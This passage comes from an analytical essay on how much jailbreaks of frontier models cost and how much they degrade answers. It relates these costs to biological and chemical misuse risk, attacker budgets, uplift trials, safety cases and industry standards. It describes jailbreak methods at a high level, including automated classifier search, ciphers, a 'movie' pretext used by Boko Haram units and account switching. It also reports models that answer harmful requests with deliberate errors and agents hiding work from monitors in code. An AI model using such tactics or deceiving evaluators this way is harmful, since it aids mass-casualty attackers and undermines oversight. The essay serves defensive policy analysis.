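|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's automated search | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Best of the other low-loss jailbreaks | 84% on two of three models | 10–14% |
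| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Close to 0% | Varied widely |

These shares are approximate because they come from only 25 prompts, but the automated search clearly did better. When it was used on Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the model lost just 2% of its accuracy. Zhu's team suspects this is because the search finds text that misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the added text and answer normally.

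The team also checked whether pushing the search further would eventually make the answers worse. Across 135 attack texts from one run, there was almost no relationship between how well a text fooled the classifier and how much it reduced accuracy (r = −0.07).

This attack took months to invent and hundreds of thousands of queries to run, which makes it one of the hardest-won jailbreaks anyone has described, yet its jailbreak tax is among the lowest. Answer quality depends on how much the finished prompt interferes with the question, not on how hard the prompt was to find.

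### Safety arguments that count on bad answers

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) bases one on how many harmful requests red-teamers can fulfil in a given time, with adjustments for other protections such as account bans. A developer could make a further adjustment by assuming that jailbroken answers are poor.

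Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) relied partly on the assumption that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. It predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and counted degraded answers as a further reduction in risk. If a jailbreak is available 20% of the time, a developer who discounts this by a third for worse answers would treat it as about 13%. If the answers are only 2% worse, the discounted figure is almost 20%.

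Some of the evidence came from the public challenge of February 2025, which asked about chemical weapons. Graders counted how many expected details each answer contained. Across the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks contained about 31% fewer of these details than answers from a model without safeguards. But on six of the questions, the average jailbroken score was within 0.2 points of the pass mark, which suggests that participants stopped once they had passed. Anthropic says this probably explains much of the gap. Participants also depended on the graders' feedback and needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question.

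Anthropic also ran a trial with 24 people who had science backgrounds but no biology experience. They had up to 16 hours to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight used only the internet, eight used a model without safeguards, and eight used a guarded model with a jailbreak an expert built for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both.

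This is the best evidence that a jailbreak can fail to help someone even after getting past the safeguards. But a trial with eight people per group will often miss a difference smaller than about 1.5 standard deviations, so the jailbreak may have helped a little. Anthropic itself warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade answers as much.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues advised developers of frontier models not to count on degraded answers in their safety cases unless they had tested the specific model, jailbreak and task. That seems right, because a developer who relied on tests of last year's model and jailbreaks would probably overestimate how much jailbreaks degrade answers now.

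### Harmless questions and long projects

Both studies use safe questions in place of dangerous ones, and a model may answer the two kinds differently. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate, subtle errors. More capable models are better at this. A biology exam wouldn't reveal the behavior, because its questions are harmless. The loss of accuracy on weapons questions could therefore be larger than the exam scores suggest, at least for models that do this. Zhu's results also come from one company's models and one subject, so they may not apply to computer security.

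Exam questions also require only one answer at a time. To test longer work, Zhu's team applied nine jailbreaks to an AI agent that carried out open-ended biology tasks with tools and helper agents. Scores fell by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the exams. One simple cipher lowered scores by only 1.7%, while another jailbreak lowered them by 75.6%.

Much of this loss probably came from keeping the work hidden. If only the first instruction is in code, the agent decodes it and does everything else in plain language, which a monitor could read. The team therefore told the agent to stay in code throughout, but it kept switching back to plain language. Staying fully hidden might have lowered accuracy further, but an attacker who designed a jailbreak for agents might lose much less. The automated search also did worse here than on the exams, which the team attributes to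 a part of the prompt that an attacker could redesign.

Jailbreaks can work on agents. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that also worked over many turns of agentic work. But getting prohibited content at every turn is different from completing a project with it.

The effect of a given tax on a long project depends on whether the user can recognize mistakes. Suppose a project needs 20 correct answers, and the model normally gets 90% right. The table assumes that errors are independent and that each retry gives a fresh chance of a correct answer.

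| Jailbreak tax | Accuracy per answer | Chance that all 20 are right, with no checking | Average questions needed if the user catches every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% | 22 |
| 5% | 85.5% | 4% | 23 |
| 33% | 60% | 0.004% | 33 |

Even a 5% tax cuts the chance of success by almost two-thirds for someone who can't check the answers, while someone who catches every error needs to ask only 11 more questions under a 33% tax. Real projects fall in between, because a failed experiment can reveal a mistake to a beginner, and a model may repeat the same error however often an expert asks. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this difference by giving a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if the user needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

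Beginners may also get less from a model than its exam scores suggest, with or without a jailbreak. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a physical laboratory, found that access to models didn't help novices complete the main sequence of tasks, although it did help them get further through the protocols. So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

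## How high must the cost be to prevent catastrophic misuse?

Whether the cost of a jailbreak stops an attacker depends on the attacker's budget. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, gave a hypothetical lone attacker $7,500 for an entire chemical, biological or radiological attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* allows a lone novice almost $30,000. FAR.AI estimates that jailbreaking the best-guarded models costs at least $14,200, about twice the first budget and half the second. At that price, only the novice with the larger budget could afford it. Both could afford the cheapest jailbreak that FAR.AI priced, which cost $58.

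### Who might try, and what they can spend

Most safety policies are written with a lone novice in mind. Lone novices have little money and no laboratory, but they far outnumber organized groups. They can also help each other. DW, the German broadcaster, cites researchers who saw supporters of extremist groups sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

The best-documented organized group is Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews with 27 former members and published the results in July 2026. Both main factions had specialist units that asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models questions and passed the answers to commanders, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Foreign operatives taught selected leaders and fighters how to prompt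 and jailbreak the models, and 30 to 50 people attended one session. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that the units had 5 to 20 members, and that Islamic State supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions.

A unit like this has plenty of labor. Testers spent a total of 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier system, and twenty people working full time would match that in just over two weeks. They would be much less skilled than those testers, but they don't seem to have needed that skill. One commander told Juelich that users could get around restrictions by saying they needed the details for a movie, a trick as simple as the claims of permission in the criminals' prompt logs. When one model refused, members tried another, and when a company blocked an account, they switched to a new one.

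Most of this happened in 2024, and AI companies told the *New York Times* that their safeguards have improved significantly since. Juelich did not test the group's methods on current models or measure how much AI improved its attacks. The advice could also be dangerous to follow. Eighteen fighters died in training when one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The group's use of AI has so far been conventional, but some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons.

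Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people, was much richer. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion, and its members included trained scientists. It also tried to make biological weapons, but these apparently killed no one. A group like that could easily afford $14,200, and it might gain a great deal from using a model to work out why its biological weapons kept failing.

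States can pay for thousands of hours of expert work or run their own models without safeguards, so no realistic jailbreaking cost will stop them. However, a government with its own weapons scientists may need an AI model's help less.

Some capable people don't need a group or much money. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Whatever those scientists intended, people with their training could do more with a jailbreak than a beginner could.

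### Why a high price deters these attackers poorly

The break-even formula from security economics assumes that the attacker wants a profit, so it doesn't apply to someone who wants to kill strangers for a cause. The cost of a jailbreak stops that person only if it exceeds the money they can raise.

The price of a jailbreak may still influence which kind of attack attackers choose. Someone with $20,000 who would have to spend most of it on a jailbreak might settle for a conventional attack. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorist groups will rely on widely available tools, exploit them opportunistically, and get results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If so, even a moderately strong safeguard could turn many groups away, at least until someone else gives them a working jailbreak.

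Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. If that is right, there is more reason for concern, because some people already want to carry out such an attack and would do so if they knew how.

For catastrophic weapons, the number of attackers who get past a safeguard also matters more than the percentage it stops. Suppose that 1,000 people want to start an epidemic, that each would have a 1% chance of succeeding with a model's help, and that an epidemic would kill 100,000 people. Without a safeguard, the expected toll is a million deaths. A safeguard that stops 99% of these people reduces the expected toll to 10,000, a large benefit, but leaves about a 10% chance that at least one of the remaining ten succeeds. A bank can absorb the losses from a new kind of fraud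 and then tighten its defences, but nobody can reverse the deaths from an epidemic.

### How much do models help novices?

Making a model harder to jailbreak protects people only if the jailbroken model would give an attacker useful help. Controlled trials try to measure this help, called uplift, by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The gains have been large on computer-based tasks and much smaller in laboratory work.

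Zhang and colleagues found the fourfold gain in accuracy on computer-based biology tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the people using them had roughly the access that a good jailbreak would provide.

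With only nine successes across both groups, the confidence interval for the ratio of their completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models might have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The group with models did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

One explanation for the weak result is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up only by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' chats and notebooks and found that, in one task, many also lacked a workable plan. Participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original analysis recorded 56 people with models as having requested the right materials,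 but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the handwork was the main obstacle. However, many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials with the right method, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded.

The models had often given the bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A trial with current models could therefore find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) similarly warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The notebook evidence is specific enough to take seriously, even though they work for SecureBio, which tries to reduce biological risks.

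In the largest planning study, Gupta, Mohanty and their colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights asked 527 non-experts to write plans for imaginary attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, to obtain and hand over nuclear material. Some used only a search engine, some also had an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

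Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological attacks. After Amazon added training and filters to address this, the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. Biology showed the least uplift of the four subjects. Two expert panels estimated the chance that the AI-assisted biology plans would cause mass casualties, and the lower of the two panels' averages was 2.6%.

However, the study counts an improvement as "material" only if it is statistically significant, covers at least 10% of the scale, and appears in both new and revised plans. On a probability scale, that means at least 10 percentage points, so a model that doubled the chance of mass casualties from 1.3% to 2.6% would fall far short.

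A trial's result also depends on what the model is compared with. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compared its new model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, instead of with the internet. Novices wrote somewhat worse plans with Beam than with Kimi K3, though the trial was small and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Comparing a new model with an existing one shows what the release adds to the help attackers can already get. It can also make each release look harmless while the help available to everyone keeps improving.

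Greater laboratory skill may not raise the danger proportionally, because an attacker has to do much more than succeed in the lab. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Adding up the risk

A simple model shows where the price of a jailbreak enters the calculation. For each group of potential attackers, the harm that the AI model adds is

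added harm = N × t × b × u × D

N is the number of people or teams in the group, and t is the share who try. Of those who try, b is the share who can get past the safeguards within their budget. The uplift, u, is the increase in their chance of success compared with other available means, and D is the damage if they succeed. The expected harm is the sum over all groups.

Suppose 1,000 people could attempt an attack, 1% of them try, and half of those can afford a jailbreak, which leaves five attackers. If the model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, it adds 0.01 successful attacks on average. If each successful attack would kill 10,000 people, the model adds 100 expected deaths. A higher price mainly reduces the share of attackers who can afford a jailbreak, although it may also discourage some people from trying.

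The next example uses invented numbers for two kinds of attacker: 1,000 novices with $500 each and 55 organized groups with $50,000 each. When the price of a jailbreak rises from $58 to $14,200, the novices can no longer afford one, but the groups still can. The units of risk combine the chance of trying, the uplift and the damage.

| Risk the model adds | Total at $58 | Total at $14,200 | Reduction |
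|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit per novice, 100 per group | 6,500 | 5,500 | 15% |
| 10 units per novice, 5 per group | 10,275 | 275 | 97% |

The same increase in price removes almost all of the risk if novices gain the most from the model, and very little if organized groups do. In both cases, a price of $501 would have removed as much risk as $14,200, and further increases would remove no more until the price passed $50,000. A 245-fold increase reduces risk only if it takes the price past somebody's budget. Real budgets vary more smoothly, but the size of an increase would still be a poor guide to how much risk it removes.

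The budgets are also less separate than the example assumes. If 29 novices pooled $500 each, they could buy a $14,200 jailbreak. If one of the 55 groups published its jailbreak, all the novices could use it almost for free until the developer fixed it. An equally capable model with weaker safeguards would have the same effect.

Researchers don't yet know which row is closer to the truth. Novices have the most to learn, but people with training and equipment are better placed to use what a model tells them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that uplift may depend on a user's existing expertise. The eight-week laboratory trial found no clear sign that participants with more biology experience gained more or less from the models, but nearly all the participants were close to beginners. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with medium or high skill.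 These trials therefore provide better estimates for the first group in the example than for the second, and the second group determines how much risk remains at $14,200.

### From red-team hours to estimated risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues, works out in detail how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of harm. It measures cost in time instead of money and considers only novices. The calculation has six steps:

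1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask on one particular route to a large-scale attack.
2. Red-teamers try to get those requests answered. Each person's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent getting past the safeguards.
3. A separate team works out how long it takes to get around account bans and identity checks. The developer adds this time to the curves, combines them and extends the trend. The result is E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.
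4. Experts estimate how many serious attempts novices make each year (a), how much damage a success would cause (D), how long novices keep trying, and how their chance of success grows with time if they have no AI assistant.
5. Experts use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate the same chance for novices who have the assistant without safeguards. They also estimate Q, the number of requests such a novice would make per day.
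6. The developer delays that second curve by the time spent on jailbreaking, calculates the risk, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

The delay in the last step follows from this equation:

p_post(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r ÷ Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success without safeguards and p_post is the chance with them. If a novice makes 5 requests a day, 100 requests take 20 days. If jailbreaking adds 40 days, the same progress takes 60 days.

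The risk in each situation is a × D × the average chance of success, where the average covers all the lengths of time that novices are willing to spend. (The published formula for the risk without an assistant contains p_pre, but the definitions require the curve for novices with no assistant.)

The table shows an example in which safeguards triple the time everything takes. All the numbers are invented, and the success rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

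| Time the novice will spend | Attempts per year | Success with no assistant | Success with no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30 | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10 | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.35 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The assistant adds 1.75 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.25 with them, a reduction of 86%. The most patient novices make a tenth of the attempts but account for 40% of the remaining risk.

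The calculation shows a much smaller benefit for a universal jailbreak. Once somebody has one, further requests take hardly any extra time, so a jailbreak that takes 7 hours to find delays the whole attempt by only 7 hours. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt as serious only if it takes more than two weeks, so a delay of one working day would barely change the risk, even though the UK AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold rise in expert effort. The delay would matter more if novices needed months to find what an expert finds in a day, or if bans and patches kept forcing them to start again.

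This makes the developer's response time very important. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak that works completely. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because attempts take a long time, so a developer who needed one month to fix the problem would be fast enough. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report similarly assumed that attackers would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes days and needs only a few answers.

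The hypothetical developer also offers rewards for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might spend. This is close to a price threshold, with the advantage that it measures what attackers would really pay. If novices have up to $30,000, the developer would have to act even on a jailbreak priced at FAR.AI's $14,200 floor.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes the number of attempts is fixed and the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. But a well-known jailbreak might inspire new attempts, and an assistant might make an attack deadlier. The method still seems better than quoting red-team hours alone, because the developer must say who the attacker is and how long that person will keep trying.

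### What current standards require

The main developers' policies identify the attackers they address but don't set a required attack cost for jailbreaks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers make a "strong case" that their safeguards are difficult to bypass reliably and for long.

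A second threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The attacker is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading programs. Under the policy, even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices with a basic relevant background. The "Critical" level includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. At both levels, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

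Official rules are no more specific about cost. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define measurable levels of risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set their own thresholds. The California law does quantify harm, defining catastrophic risk partly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

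| Standard | Attacker it names | Required cost of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | No figure; "difficult" to get around |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Team with millions of dollars | No figure; reliable jailbreaks "unlikely" |
| OpenAI, High level | Novices with a basic relevant background | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, first level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No figure |
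| EU Code of Practice, risk levels | None | No figure |
| California Senate Bill 53, thresholds | None | No figure |
| Clymer and colleagues, example only | Novice with under $30,000 | More than a novice might spend |

Anthropic commits to one concrete minimum, which is that its classifiers will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Outsiders could check this by running the same attacks on both sets of classifiers. But the UK institute's automated search has since broken Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 per run, so a safeguard could meet this minimum and still be cheap to defeat for anyone with a similar search program.

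The policy also no longer commits Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it can't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, mainly because pausing would have put it behind less careful competitors, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. This separation fits the risk model, in which making one developer's model hard to jailbreak prevents little misuse if another developer's equally capable model is easy to jailbreak. It also means that missing the recommended standard no longer automatically stops a release.

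GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, has proposed a way to make such claims comparable. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared tests, with separate results for each kind of biological risk and for harmless requests that they wrongly block.
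2. Report in a standard way how easily people can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Judge safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model, since the same model may have different protections on different platforms.
4. Say in advance how the requirements will become stricter as the model provides more uplift.
5. Report how new findings change the assessment.
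6. Give vetted researchers access to capabilities that other users can't have.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever those researchers face fewer restrictions.

The second recommendation comes closest to a standard for attack cost, because it would require developers to report both how hard a jailbreak is and how good the resulting answers are. None of the recommendations sets a minimum cost. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would show whether a deployment has adequate protection against different kinds of attacker. By contrast, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard doesn't specify a kind of attacker and requires only that known and easily discovered attacks fail.

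### Should there be a fixed figure?

The main argument for a fixed figure is that outsiders could check whether a developer meets it. A developer can call a safeguard "robust" whether a jailbreak costs $58 or $58,000, and a claim to "sufficiently minimize" risk is almost impossible to disprove. If a developer promised that no universal jailbreak would cost less than $10,000, finding one that cost $300 would prove the promise false. A figure agreed in advance would also make it harder for a company to lower its standards when rushing to release a model.

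A measured attack cost could go out of date quickly because one published tool can make a safeguard cheap to break. Developers could also train their models against the particular attacks testers use to measure that cost.

A more basic objection to setting a single figure for all models is that the right figure depends on what the model can do. A $500 jailbreak may be harmless if the model provides little more information than a textbook, but even $50,000 may be too low a price if the model can replace a rare specialist. This is why GovAI wants stricter requirements for models that provide more uplift.

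A standard that specifies the attacker's resources and skills, rather than the price of an attack, would avoid most of these problems. It could require, for example, that a person with $30,000, no special training and access to everything on public and criminal markets be unable to get reliable help with a mass-casualty weapon. Testers would repeat the attempt with that budget whenever new tools appeared. Safeguards would then have to get stronger as attacks became cheaper, and a single success would fail the model. A failed attempt would still be weaker evidence than a success, so testers would have to disclose enough about their skill and methods for others to judge them.

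This approach works for novices and perhaps for small groups. But no developer could plausibly make jailbreaks expensive enough to stop an organization as rich as Aum Shinrikyo. Protection against such groups depends more on detecting them during the weeks or months they need the AI model, and on the other terms in the risk model. Clymer and colleagues point out that society can also make attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging, for instance by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do. These measures also work against attackers who can jailbreak the model for free.
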